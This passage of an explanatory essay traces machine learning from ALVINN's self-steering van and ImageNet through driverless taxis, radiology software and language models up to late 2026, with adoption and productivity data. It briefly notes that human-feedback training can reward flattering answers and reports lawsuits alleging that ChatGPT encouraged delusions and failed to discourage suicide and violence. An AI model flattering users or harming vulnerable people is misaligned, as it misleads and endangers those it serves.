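In 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues) reported a top-5 error of 4.94% for its networks, below the much-quoted human score of 5.1%. That score comes from one person, the better of the annotators tested, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*. The winning error fell to 2.25% in 2017, and the organisers then retired this part of the contest.

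But naming an object in a photograph is a small part of seeing. In 2014, the lowest error rate was 6.7% for naming an object and 25.3% when the program also had to draw a box roughly around it. Even for naming alone, the best accuracy in each category from 2012 to 2014 ranged from 100% for red foxes to 59% among the hardest categories, which included hooks, water bottles and restaurants.

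## Driving and radiology, where use came long after demonstration

Driving tolerates far fewer errors than photo search, which is still useful if it mislabels one picture in twenty. Around 1990, a neural network could already steer a van, but the public could not hail a driverless taxi until 2020. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that neural networks would soon outperform radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, but hospitals are still hiring radiologists.

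### A van that learned a road in five minutes

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) steered the Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* described a first version trained on 1,200 artificial pictures of roads. It followed a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second. The university's best hand-written program drove about as accurately and twice as fast, but had taken many months to develop, while the network trained in half an hour.

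The later version in Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* was smaller. Its input was a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels. All 960 pixels fed into five hidden units, which fed into 30 output units representing steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. Backpropagation adjusted all 4,950 weights.

The program was trained to produce a "hill" of activity across its output units, centred on the correct steering direction. If that direction lay midway between two units, the target was 0.98 for both, 0.80 for the next unit on each side, then 0.54, and so on. Slightly different views of the road therefore required only slightly different outputs, which made the task easier to learn. To steer, the program found the most active unit and averaged the directions around it, weighted by activity. If units 14, 15 and 16 had activities of 0.5, 1.0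 and 0.8, the direction would be (14 × 0.5 + 15 × 1.0 + 16 × 0.8)/2.3, or about 15.1, slightly to the right of unit 15.

Each training example paired a camera image with the steering of a person driving the van at about 4 miles per hour. This caused two problems. A good driver stays in the middle of the road, so the network would never learn how to get back there after drifting. And a long straight stretch would produce so many similar images that the network would lose its ability to take bends.

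Pomerleau solved this by shifting each image sideways by computer, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimetres, and correcting the steering direction for each shift. This turned one image into fifteen examples, most of which showed the van off course. The program kept a set of 200 examples. In each round it replaced the ten that the network already handled best and five others chosen at random with the fifteen new ones, then ran backpropagation once over the whole set. About 50 rounds were enough, and they took five minutes and a third of a mile of driving.

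ALVINN could then drive on parts of the road it had never seen, at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. Other systems using sensors had driven the van at less than half that speed. In Germany, Ernst Dickmanns's hand-written system was already driving at 60 miles per hour, but it relied on features of motorways such as painted lines. ALVINN's advantage was that it could learn to drive on a dirt track, a bicycle path or a two-lane highway without anyone writing a new program.

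In Mitchell's lecture, Pomerleau recalls that the network steered basically the whole way on a trip of about 100 miles on Interstate 79 from Pittsburgh to Erie. *Defense and Civilian Applications of the ALVINN Robot Driving System* (Pomerleau, 1994) reported speeds of up to 70 miles per hour and distances of over 90 miles without human intervention.

Those were ALVINN's best runs. A Time reporter who rode with it in the mid-1990s watched it lurch across the highway at 88 kilometres per hour and skid onto the gravel shoulder before a graduate student took the wheel. Pomerleau told the magazine that fully automated driving "may be a ways off". The team's nearer goal was a device to warn sleepy drivers.

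ALVINN had also learned only to follow a road. At a fork, the first version could favour both branches at once and waver between them. It could not handle traffic lights or pedestrians, which are rare on motorways.

### From the desert to the street

In March 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself across about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best entry, from Carnegie Mellon, covered little more than seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford's Stanley won. Stanley's lasers could measure the ground only at short range. Its software used the ground that the lasers showed was safe as labelled examples, and learned to recognise similar ground further ahead in the camera image. In the third race, in 2007, vehicles had to obey traffic rules among other cars on the streets of a disused air base, and six finished. Google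 hired several of the leading engineers and in 2009 began the project that became Waymo.

Public forecasts then promised self-driving cars far sooner than engineers could deliver them, especially after deep learning's success in vision. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that there would be more than a million Tesla robotaxis the following year. None of these predictions came true on time. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona, even though a safety driver was at the wheel. The roboticist Brooks (2017) had warned that people were overestimating AI in the short run, as they had in the 1960s and 1980s.

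Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020, about thirty years after ALVINN. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* that Waymo provided 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024, and operated in 15 US cities by late October 2026. According to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), the service opened to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa on 14 October.

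In February the company reported more than 400,000 rides a week across six metropolitan areas. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses more recent data from the state regulator and gives 1,528,823 rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week, 50% more than a year earlier. Growth has been uneven. Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months, and weekly rides in July and August fell below June's level.

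The service still needs people. From July to September, remote staff helped Waymo's cars in California 161,824 times, about once every 206 miles. That figure is not comparable to ALVINN's 90 miles, because ALVINN's supervisor had to grab the wheel to prevent a crash, whereas a Waymo car can stop and get help. The cars drove nearly half of their miles in those three months without a passenger. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo and other businesses, lost $2.05 billion in the quarter on revenue of $372 million.

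Waymo publishes its crash record for 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in five areas.

| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row works out to about three crashes for Waymo, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo made the comparison itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require, and it lists the reports so that others can check its counts. The human figures come from police records and give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. The human rate of serious crashes is 0.39 in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix, but even Phoenix's rate is about ten times Waymo's overall rate, so differences between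 cities can't explain the result.

Crashes fell most where one driver's care makes the most difference. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, compared with 48% for front-to-rear collisions, probably because even a careful car can be hit from behind. Quartz (2026) reports the objection that Waymo drives only on urban roads it has already mapped. The figures are therefore weak evidence about its safety on snowbound country roads. They also do not establish whether Waymo prevents deaths, because at the American rate of about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, only about three would be expected over the whole distance Waymo has driven.

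Routine use therefore began in 2020, but it has not yet had consequences for society, at least nationally. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, and Waymo's total mileage up to June is less than 0.01% of that, too little to affect the country's accident figures.

### Why the last mistakes take so long

Suppose a car makes one dangerous mistake every 100 miles at its first successful demonstration, and each tenfold cut in this rate takes five years of work. The numbers are invented, but Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's computer vision team, has described progress similarly. He said that each additional "nine" of reliability (from 90% to 99%, then to 99.9%) takes about the same amount of work.

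| Years of work after the demonstration | Miles per mistake | Chance of a faultless 100-mile drive | Mistakes in 12,000 miles, about a year's driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 37% | 120 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 90% | 12 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 99% | 1.2 |
| 15 | 100,000 | 99.9% | 0.12 |
| 20 | 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 0.012 |

After five years, nine out of ten 100-mile drives go perfectly, and the car looks so nearly finished that an investor who took a ride could easily promise a product by year seven. But human drivers in Waymo's comparison have an injury crash only about once every 265,000 miles. The car would not match that rate until year 17 if every mistake caused an injury, or year 12 if only one in ten did.

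One reason to expect equal effort at each step is that mistakes come from many different situations, and engineers meet the common ones first. A situation that comes up every 1,000 miles will occur about a thousand times in a million miles of testing, while one that comes up every million miles may not occur at all. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) gives the example of a box falling off a lorry ahead. Each step needs about ten times as much driving as the last, just as the grammar checker needed ten times as much text for each gain in accuracy. The steps take equal time only if the fleet grows tenfold at each step, or if engineers can create the rare cases artificially, as Pomerleau did by shifting images.

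Proving that a car is safe is slow too. If crashes happen independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of none in *m* miles is *e*^(−*rm*). That falls to 5% when *rm* is about 3, so a company needs about 3/*r* crash-free miles to be reasonably sure that its cars have a lower rate than *r*. For the human rate of serious crashes, 0.21 per million miles, this is 14 million miles, which would take a hundred test cars almost three years if each drove 50,000 miles a year. For the human rate of deaths, 1.2 per 100 million miles, it would take them 50 years, and a major change to the software during that time would weaken the earlier evidence.

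### Radiologists after 2016

Hinton advised in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Prospect reports that by 2025 the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital group, was using more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology. It also employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016, for a total of more than 400 according to the New York Times.

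The Mayo Clinic is unusually rich and might have grown anyway, but Deena Mousa found the same trend nationally in a 2025 article for *Works in Progress*. American radiology training programmes offered a record 1,208 places that year, although regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology. Hinton has since withdrawn the forecast. He told the New York Times that he had meant it to cover only image analysis, and that it was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

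Most of the products do one narrow job. Some measure an organ, such as a kidney, that a radiologist would otherwise outline by hand. Others look for signs of a stroke or bleeding in the brain and move urgent scans to the front of the queue. A radiologist still reads the scan and signs the report.

Hospitals had reason to be cautious, because earlier software had spread before anyone knew whether it helped. In 1998, US regulators approved a program that marked suspicious spots on mammograms (breast X-rays). *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) examined 43 American centres. Where radiologists began using such programs, biopsies rose by about 20%, with no clear increase in the number of cancers found.

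Newer software has now had a much better test. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening or screening supported by software. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the supported group, software scored each mammogram for risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms scoring up to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The researchers followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one.

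| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI group had no more false alarms, and in interim results radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do. The rate of interval cancers per woman was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data were consistent with anything from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. The trial met its main aim, which was to show that AI support did not raise this rate by more than 20%.

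The uncertain result matters more than the higher detection rate. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, with only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives later, or some may have grown too slowly to ever cause harm. AI clearly saves radiologists time, but it will take longer to learn whether the extra detections help patients.

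### Different reasons for delay

Rare mistakes delay driverless taxis and radiology software in different ways. A driverless taxi has to be safe before it carries its first passenger, because a person can't reliably take over at a second's notice. A scan can wait for a radiologist, so radiology software can be useful long before it can work alone, like the bank's cheque reader, which passed doubtful cheques to a clerk. But hospitals still need radiologists to check the software.

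Liability also depends on whether a person remains in charge. A radiologist who signs a report is responsible for it, so a hospital can buy software without deciding who would be responsible if the software made a mistake unsupervised. When a car has no driver, the blame is likely to fall on the company that runs it. In October 2023 a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' taxi company, dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver in another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, accusing it of withholding information, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the following year.

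But regulation explains little of the thirty-year gap between ALVINN and the Phoenix service, because for most of that time nobody had a car ready for approval. It matters more now. Hubbard notes that Waymo needed California's permission, granted in August 2026, to extend its service to 18 counties. Regulators had cleared hundreds of radiology products while the number of training places for radiologists was still rising, so approval can't have been the main obstacle to replacing radiologists either.

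The number of tasks in the job is a better explanation. A taxi driver's work is mostly driving, so a system that drives well enough can take over nearly all of it, though Waymo still employs remote helpers. Radiologists read scans, but they also decide which scan a patient needs, discuss results with other doctors, and perform procedures such as biopsies. Software that reads one kind of image does none of this other work, and if it makes reading cheaper, doctors may order more scans.

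A hospital that wanted software to clear mammograms without a radiologist would face the same difficulty as the taxi companies. In the Swedish trial, only about seven women in every 1,000 had a cancer found at screening or in the next two years, and fewer than two had one that screening missed. Missed cancers were so rare that even a trial of 106,000 women was too small to show whether AI support reduces their number.

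## Language models from 2017 to 2026

Language models are neural networks trained to predict text, and recent ones are trained further to answer questions, reason and act. They avoided most of the obstacles that delayed driverless taxis and radiology software. A chatbot can be useful long before it is reliable, because the user can read an answer and discard it. Anyone with a phone can use one, without a scanner, a vehicle or a permit.

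### Predicting the next word

A language model takes in some text and gives a probability to every word that could come next. Suppose the text is "the river bank", the next word is really "flooded", and the network gave that word a probability *p* of 2%. The usual measure of error is −ln *p*, here 3.91. Backpropagation changes every weight slightly, so that next time the probability might be 2.1% and the error 3.86. Training repeats this for billions or trillions of words. (Real models predict tokens, which are common words and pieces of rarer ones.)

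Nobody has to label the text used to train a language model, because it already contains the answers, as it did for Microsoft's grammar checker in 2001. This idea is called self-supervised learning, and in Mitchell's lecture LeCun describes its wider acceptance as a big change of mindset. A language model could train on the whole web without the paid checkers that ImageNet had needed.

Predicting text well requires knowledge as well as grammar. To continue "The capital of Australia is", a network needs some geography, and to continue "17 + 25 =" it needs arithmetic. The family-tree network of 1986 had likewise learned about generations by being trained to complete three-word facts. But training a model to predict text rewards likely text, whether or not it is true, so the model also learns common mistakes.

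### What attention does

Before 2017, most networks for text were recurrent, which means they processed one word at a time and carried forward a summary of the earlier words. Information from an early word could fade before it was needed. The network also had to finish each word before starting the next, so a GPU could not process them together and spent much of its time idle.

Attention lets a network combine information from any two words directly. LeCun recalls that Yoshua Bengio and Kyunghyun Cho added attention to a translation network and got very good results with a much smaller model than Ilya Sutskever's. Within a few months, all the big translation companies were using it. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) then introduced the transformer, which kept attention and removed the recurrent part.

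For each word, a transformer uses learned weights to calculate three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It compares one word's query with the keys of all the words by multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. It divides each total by the square root of the key's length, which keeps the totals from growing too large to train well. A function called softmax then raises *e* to the power of each result and divides by the sum, so that the weights add up to 1. The output is the average of the values, using those weights. In matrix form, with one row per word and keys of length *d*, this is

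Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*)*V*.

In the phrase "the river bank", "bank" could refer to water or money. Suppose the query for "bank" is (2, 0, 1, 1) and the two numbers in each value stand for water and money. These numbers are invented, and those in a real network rarely have such clear meanings.

| Word | Key | Query times key | Divided by √4 | *e* to that power | Weight | Value |
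|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |
| river | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (2, 0) |
| bank | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (1, 1) |

The output is 0.67 × (2, 0) + 0.24 × (1, 1) = (1.58, 0.24). The value for "bank" was evenly split between water and money, but the output is mostly about water. If the middle word were "savings", with the same key and a value of (0, 2), the output would be (0.24, 1.58). The network adds the output to its existing numbers for "bank" and passes the result to the next step. The 2017 model did eight of these calculations in parallel in each attention layer, each with its own learned weights.

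While a transformer is learning to predict the next word, it must not see later words, or it could predict "bank" after "river" by copying it from the text. It therefore sets each word's match with every later word to minus infinity, which gives the later word a weight of zero. One pass over a 1,000-word text then provides about a thousand predictions to learn from, and the GPU can work on all of them together. The disadvantage is that doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons, because every word is compared with every other.

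Vaswani and colleagues tested the design on translation. Their larger model trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs. On English-to-German translation, it scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The best earlier system, which combined several networks, scored 26.4 and used more than three times as much computation in training.

### From predicting text to doing work

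In 2018 Google's BERT and OpenAI's first GPT separated training into two stages. The first stage, pretraining, used large amounts of ordinary text, and the second adapted the network to a particular task with a much smaller set of labelled examples. BERT predicted words that had been removed from the middle of a passage, while GPT predicted the next word, which LeCun says turned out to scale better. Google began using BERT to interpret search queries in October 2019, at first for about one in ten English searches in the United States.

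OpenAI researchers reported in 2020 that prediction error fell smoothly as models grew. Each tenfold increase in training compute cut the error by about 11%, if most of the extra compute went into a larger model rather than more text. This pattern resembled the steady gains of the 2001 grammar checker, and it gave companies a reason to pay for much larger models before knowing what those models could do.

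GPT-3, also from 2020, had 175 billion weights and used nearly 14,000 times as much training computation as the larger 2017 transformer. When people put a few examples of a task in the prompt, it often continued the pattern without further training. In OpenAI's test, it got every two-digit addition right, while a version with 13 billion weights got only about half right. A smooth fall in prediction error can therefore produce a jump in a particular ability. Part of the jump comes from all-or-nothing scoring. A model that gets each digit of a three-digit answer right 70% of the time gets the whole answer right 34% of the time. At 95% per digit, it gets the whole answer right 86% of the time.

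GPT-3 was awkward to use because it continued text instead of following instructions. Given a question, it might add more questions, like those on a web page. In early 2022 OpenAI described how it had addressed this by training on human feedback. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. A second network learned to give each answer a score *r* so that the chance of people preferring answer A to answer B was σ(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>), where σ is the S-shaped function used in the networks of the 1980s. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, that chance is σ(1), or 73%. OpenAI then trained the language model to produce answers with higher scores.

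People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-weight model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Human labels were still important, but tens of thousands of prompts were enough because the model had already learned most of its abilities in pretraining. One weakness of the method is that people sometimes prefer a flattering or confident answer to a correct one. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with a similar method, on 30 November 2022.

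In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first widely used model trained to reason at length before answering. This training uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics or code with tests, so nobody has to write out the correct reasoning. If the model gets two of eight attempts at a problem right, its average score is 0.25. In a simplified version of one common method, each correct attempt counts as 0.75 above average and each wrong one as 0.25 below. Training then makes the words in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely.

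In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported applying this training method directly to a pretrained model, whose accuracy on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The method works best where answers are easy to check, which helps explain why models have improved faster at mathematics and programming than at work that is harder to score.

An agent is a language model connected to tools. The model writes a command, such as a web search or a click on a button, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text. The model then predicts the next command. According to OpenAI, by 2026 its GPT-6 Astra could fill in online forms, update customer records, install software and test websites. It completed 72.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task. The company's previous model completed 65.7%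 and took about 75 minutes.

Long tasks leave more room for error. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects itself would finish a 50-step task only 61% of the time. Agents can often notice a failed command and try again, so they do better than this, but someone may still have to check the result.

### Capabilities in December 2026

Companies release models so quickly that ordinary benchmarks soon stop being informative. Epoch AI estimates that leading models reach nearly full marks on a typical benchmark within one to three years, so it combines many benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses scores from models that took some of the same tests to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on one scale. It can then compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, much as chess ratings can compare players who have never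 played each other.

Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. GPT-4 scored about 126 when OpenAI released it in March 2023. Epoch gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 in November 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. The best score rose 24 points in the 15 months after GPT-5, compared with 20 points in the nearly 14 months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

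Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models, while models without reasoning training gained 6 points a year. Some of this difference may be because companies put their best efforts into reasoning models. DeepSeek's experiment is better evidence for the effect of reasoning training, because it started from a single model. Competition has also become closer. GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, and Epoch AI found that no later model had led for even a third as long.

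The fastest change has been in mathematics. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, and Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in mid-2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% for that model.

Models have also solved previously unsolved problems. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, disputes the credit for the method. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November.

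A LessWrong post of December 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports solutions to two open problems in the physics of black holes. The new model also rewrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form a computer can check, which took 30 hours.

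The same models still fail at a lot of office work. *DAYJOB*, by the training-data company Surge AI, tested agents on 50 professional tax assignments with 1,789 files, in which they had to spot issues the client might have overlooked. An attempt passed only if it met at least 95% of the marking criteria. The best model passed on 10.8% of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra on 4.8%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models on real tasks from Epoch's staff and found that none met the standard expected of an employee.

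These results are consistent with the mathematical ones. A mathematical problem is usually stated in full and its proof can be checked, whereas a tax adviser has to work out what is missing from a client's records. The strict pass mark may understate how useful the agents are to an accountant who corrects their drafts, but it is a fair test of whether they could do the job alone.

### Trying a tool and depending on it

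OpenAI said that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, and Tech.eu reported over 800 million in October 2025. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's total at 1.2 billion in September 2026. Someone who asks for one recipe in a week counts as a weekly user, so these figures measure reach much better than dependence. ChatGPT Work and Codex, the company's agents for office work and programming, had just over 35 million weekly users, about 3% of the total, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026).

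The best long series on business use of AI comes from the US Census Bureau, which surveys businesses every two weeks. Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) gives the earlier figures, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives the later ones.

| Date | What the business had used AI for in the last two weeks | Share answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Producing goods or services | 3.7% |
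| Late 2025 | Producing goods or services | About 10% |
| November 2025 | Any business function | 17.3% |
| September–October 2026 | Any business function | 24.6% |

The jump in late 2025 came mainly from the survey's wider question, so only figures with the same wording are comparable. On the newer wording, AI use rose by about two fifths in eleven months. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculates that 40.7% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four. He also found that from 19 October 2026 the survey asks about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI because of an executive order, which may make the next figures harder to compare.

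Other surveys give very different levels of AI use. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that use among British businesses doubled from 16% to 32% in a year. The interviews for the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) took place between January and April, so the current figure is probably higher. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) reports that more than half of American businesses were paying for an AI product by September 2026. That figure apparently comes from customers of Ramp, a business payment card company, who may be more willing than most to try new software.

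*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figure and also has the best evidence on how much people use the tools. In its survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, 69% of firms used AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, so they could probably have managed without it for a week.

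Spending is stronger evidence of dependence than a survey answer, because companies tend to cancel tools they don't use. Fortune, citing a securities filing, reported that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. But some of that revenue comes from customers who are experimenting, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter.

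### Effects on work and science

Language models can make people faster at particular tasks. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied about 5,000 customer-support agents at a company that gradually introduced an assistant based on GPT-3. The assistant suggested replies, which the agents could edit or ignore. With it, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and the least experienced improved the most.

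Effects on whole firms are much harder to find. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. This may be because people use AI for only a small part of the week. If AI makes someone 15% faster for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week, their weekly output rises by only about 0.6%, too little for most managers to notice.

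Census Bureau survey data are also good evidence against large job losses from AI by early 2026. Between November 2025 and February 2026, 2.3% of businesses said AI had increased their employment in the previous six months, 2.0% said it had reduced it, and 95.7% reported no change. Tabarrok notes that the answers had hardly changed in two years, even though many more firms were using AI. The survey could miss smaller effects, such as a firm hiring fewer graduates than it otherwise would have, and it predates the stronger agents released later in 2026.

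The executives expected larger effects over the next three years. On average, they predicted that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%. Employees expected employment to rise by 0.5%. Both forecasts are guesses, and the technology has changed greatly since the survey.

Scientists use AI much more heavily. For *AI in Science* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they thought it saved them almost seven hours a week. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 25% said it had shrunk. An experiment that AI can suggest in seconds may still take months to do in the laboratory.

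People are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools they used are now old, so the slowdown probably no longer applies, but their misjudgement is a reason to treat the seven hours with caution. Another is that Google, which sells AI, was one of the organisations behind the survey of scientists.

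Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026), in *From inference to prediction*, searched for 255 machine learning terms in the titles and abstracts of papers since 1990 and found 4.9 million that used at least one. The terms included linear regression, a statistical method much older than computers, so the counts overstate the use of machine learning in the narrower sense. In the 1990s, papers using these terms made up less than 2% of every broad area of science. Their share jumped in 2015 with deep networks, and a second wave after 2022 relied on commercial language models. Researchers can't inspect the data or training behind these commercial models, so they may be unable to explain or repeat a result.

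### Education and harm

Randomised trials of AI tutors have given conflicting results. Google DeepMind reported in June 2026 that eight weeks of teacher-led use of its Gemini tutor in Sierra Leone raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress. The students who were already strongest gained most. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, August 2026) found that Khan Academy's lessons in 18 Tennessee middle schools produced similarly small gains with or without an AI tutor, which students seldom used. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, October 2026) found that access to a tutor lowered final grades at an American university by 0.37 standard deviations.

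The trials show that access to a tutor is not enough on its own to help students, but they can't identify why their results differed, because the students' ages, the subjects and the tutors also differed. The results are consistent with the view that a tutor helps when a teacher makes sure students work with it, and does harm when students use it to avoid the work.

Serious harm is rarer and harder to measure. Tech Policy Press reported that eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after a similar suit by Florida in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, although the chatbot had encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. It says it has built strong protections for young users.

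These are allegations, and even a proven case would not show how common such harm is. But a product with 1.2 billion weekly users can hurt many people even if it fails very rarely. If it gave seriously harmful advice to one user in 100,000 each week, about 12,000 people a week would receive it. There is no public count of harmful conversations comparable to the crash reports that driverless taxi companies have to publish.

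### Dating the three stages

"Attention Is All You Need" demonstrated the transformer on translation in 2017. The demonstration of a general language model is better dated to GPT-3 in 2020, since one network could attempt many tasks from a few examples. Routine use began early, with little public notice. Google was using BERT in search in 2019, a year after presenting it. The customer-support company in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study had given its AI assistant to many agents by early 2021, less than a year after OpenAI opened access to GPT-3. Firms in general adopted such tools later, mostly after ChatGPT came out in 2022.

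When language models began to have a wide social effect depends on the standard used. By late 2023, three years after GPT-3, ChatGPT was changing the information that 100 million people saw each week, which meets the standard applied earlier to search and recommendations. Another standard is a measured change in national employment or productivity, which the surveys of early 2026 had not yet found.

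Even the longest of these gaps is much shorter than the seven years between the 1989 digit network and routine cheque reading, or the thirty between ALVINN and a public driverless taxi service. The comparison somewhat favours language models, because the gap before ChatGPT would be 36 years if counted from the 1986 family-tree network. But once a network could follow ordinary written instructions, OpenAI needed only a website to offer it to the public.

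## What the cases share and what drove the acceleration

Language models went from demonstration to routine use faster than any other case. The table compares all six cases and gives the gaps in years.

| Case | Demonstration | Routine use | Gap | Societal consequence | Further gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, from the programs of about 1980 | 1980 | Before 2010 | Under 30 | No clear date | |
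| Handwriting and cheques | 1989 | 1996 | 7 | None measured | |
| Spam filters and recommendations | 1998 | 2003 | 5 | Late 2000s, in what people see | About 5 |
| Image recognition | 2012 | By 2017 | 5 or less | No clear date | |
| Driverless taxis | About 1990 | 2020 | About 30 | Not yet | Over 6 |
| Language models | 2020 | 2021 | 1 | 2023, in what people see | Nearly 3 |

The wait for routine use fell from seven years for cheque reading to five for spam filters, three for speech recognition and one for language models. In these cases a company could add the learned program to equipment or software that its customers already had. Driverless taxis are an exception to this pattern. Short waits also aren't new, since telephone engineers adopted Widrow's 1959 learning rule within about ten years.

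Part of the shortening also comes from when we measure it. In 2026, the table can give a gap for a system first demonstrated in 2020 only if that system reached routine use within six years. Slower systems have no figure yet, just as driverless taxis would have had none in 2010. The cases are also ones people remember because they succeeded, so they leave out demonstrations that led nowhere.

Effects on wages, health or accidents show no sign of arriving sooner. Both dates in the "societal consequence" column are based on changes in the information people see, and none of the six cases has yet produced a measured change in national employment, health or road deaths.

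Labelled examples were easy to get for most of the systems, so the waits differed mainly because mistakes in driving do far more damage than mistakes in reading cheques or answering questions.

### Would steady growth have looked the same?

A field that grows at a constant rate can look as if it suddenly took off. Suppose some measure of machine learning starts at 1 and grows by 50% a year for 40 years.

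| Years | Level | Share of final level |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 | 0.0005% |
| 20 | 3,325 | 0.03% |
| 30 | 191,751 | 1.7% |
| 40 | 11,057,332 | 100% |

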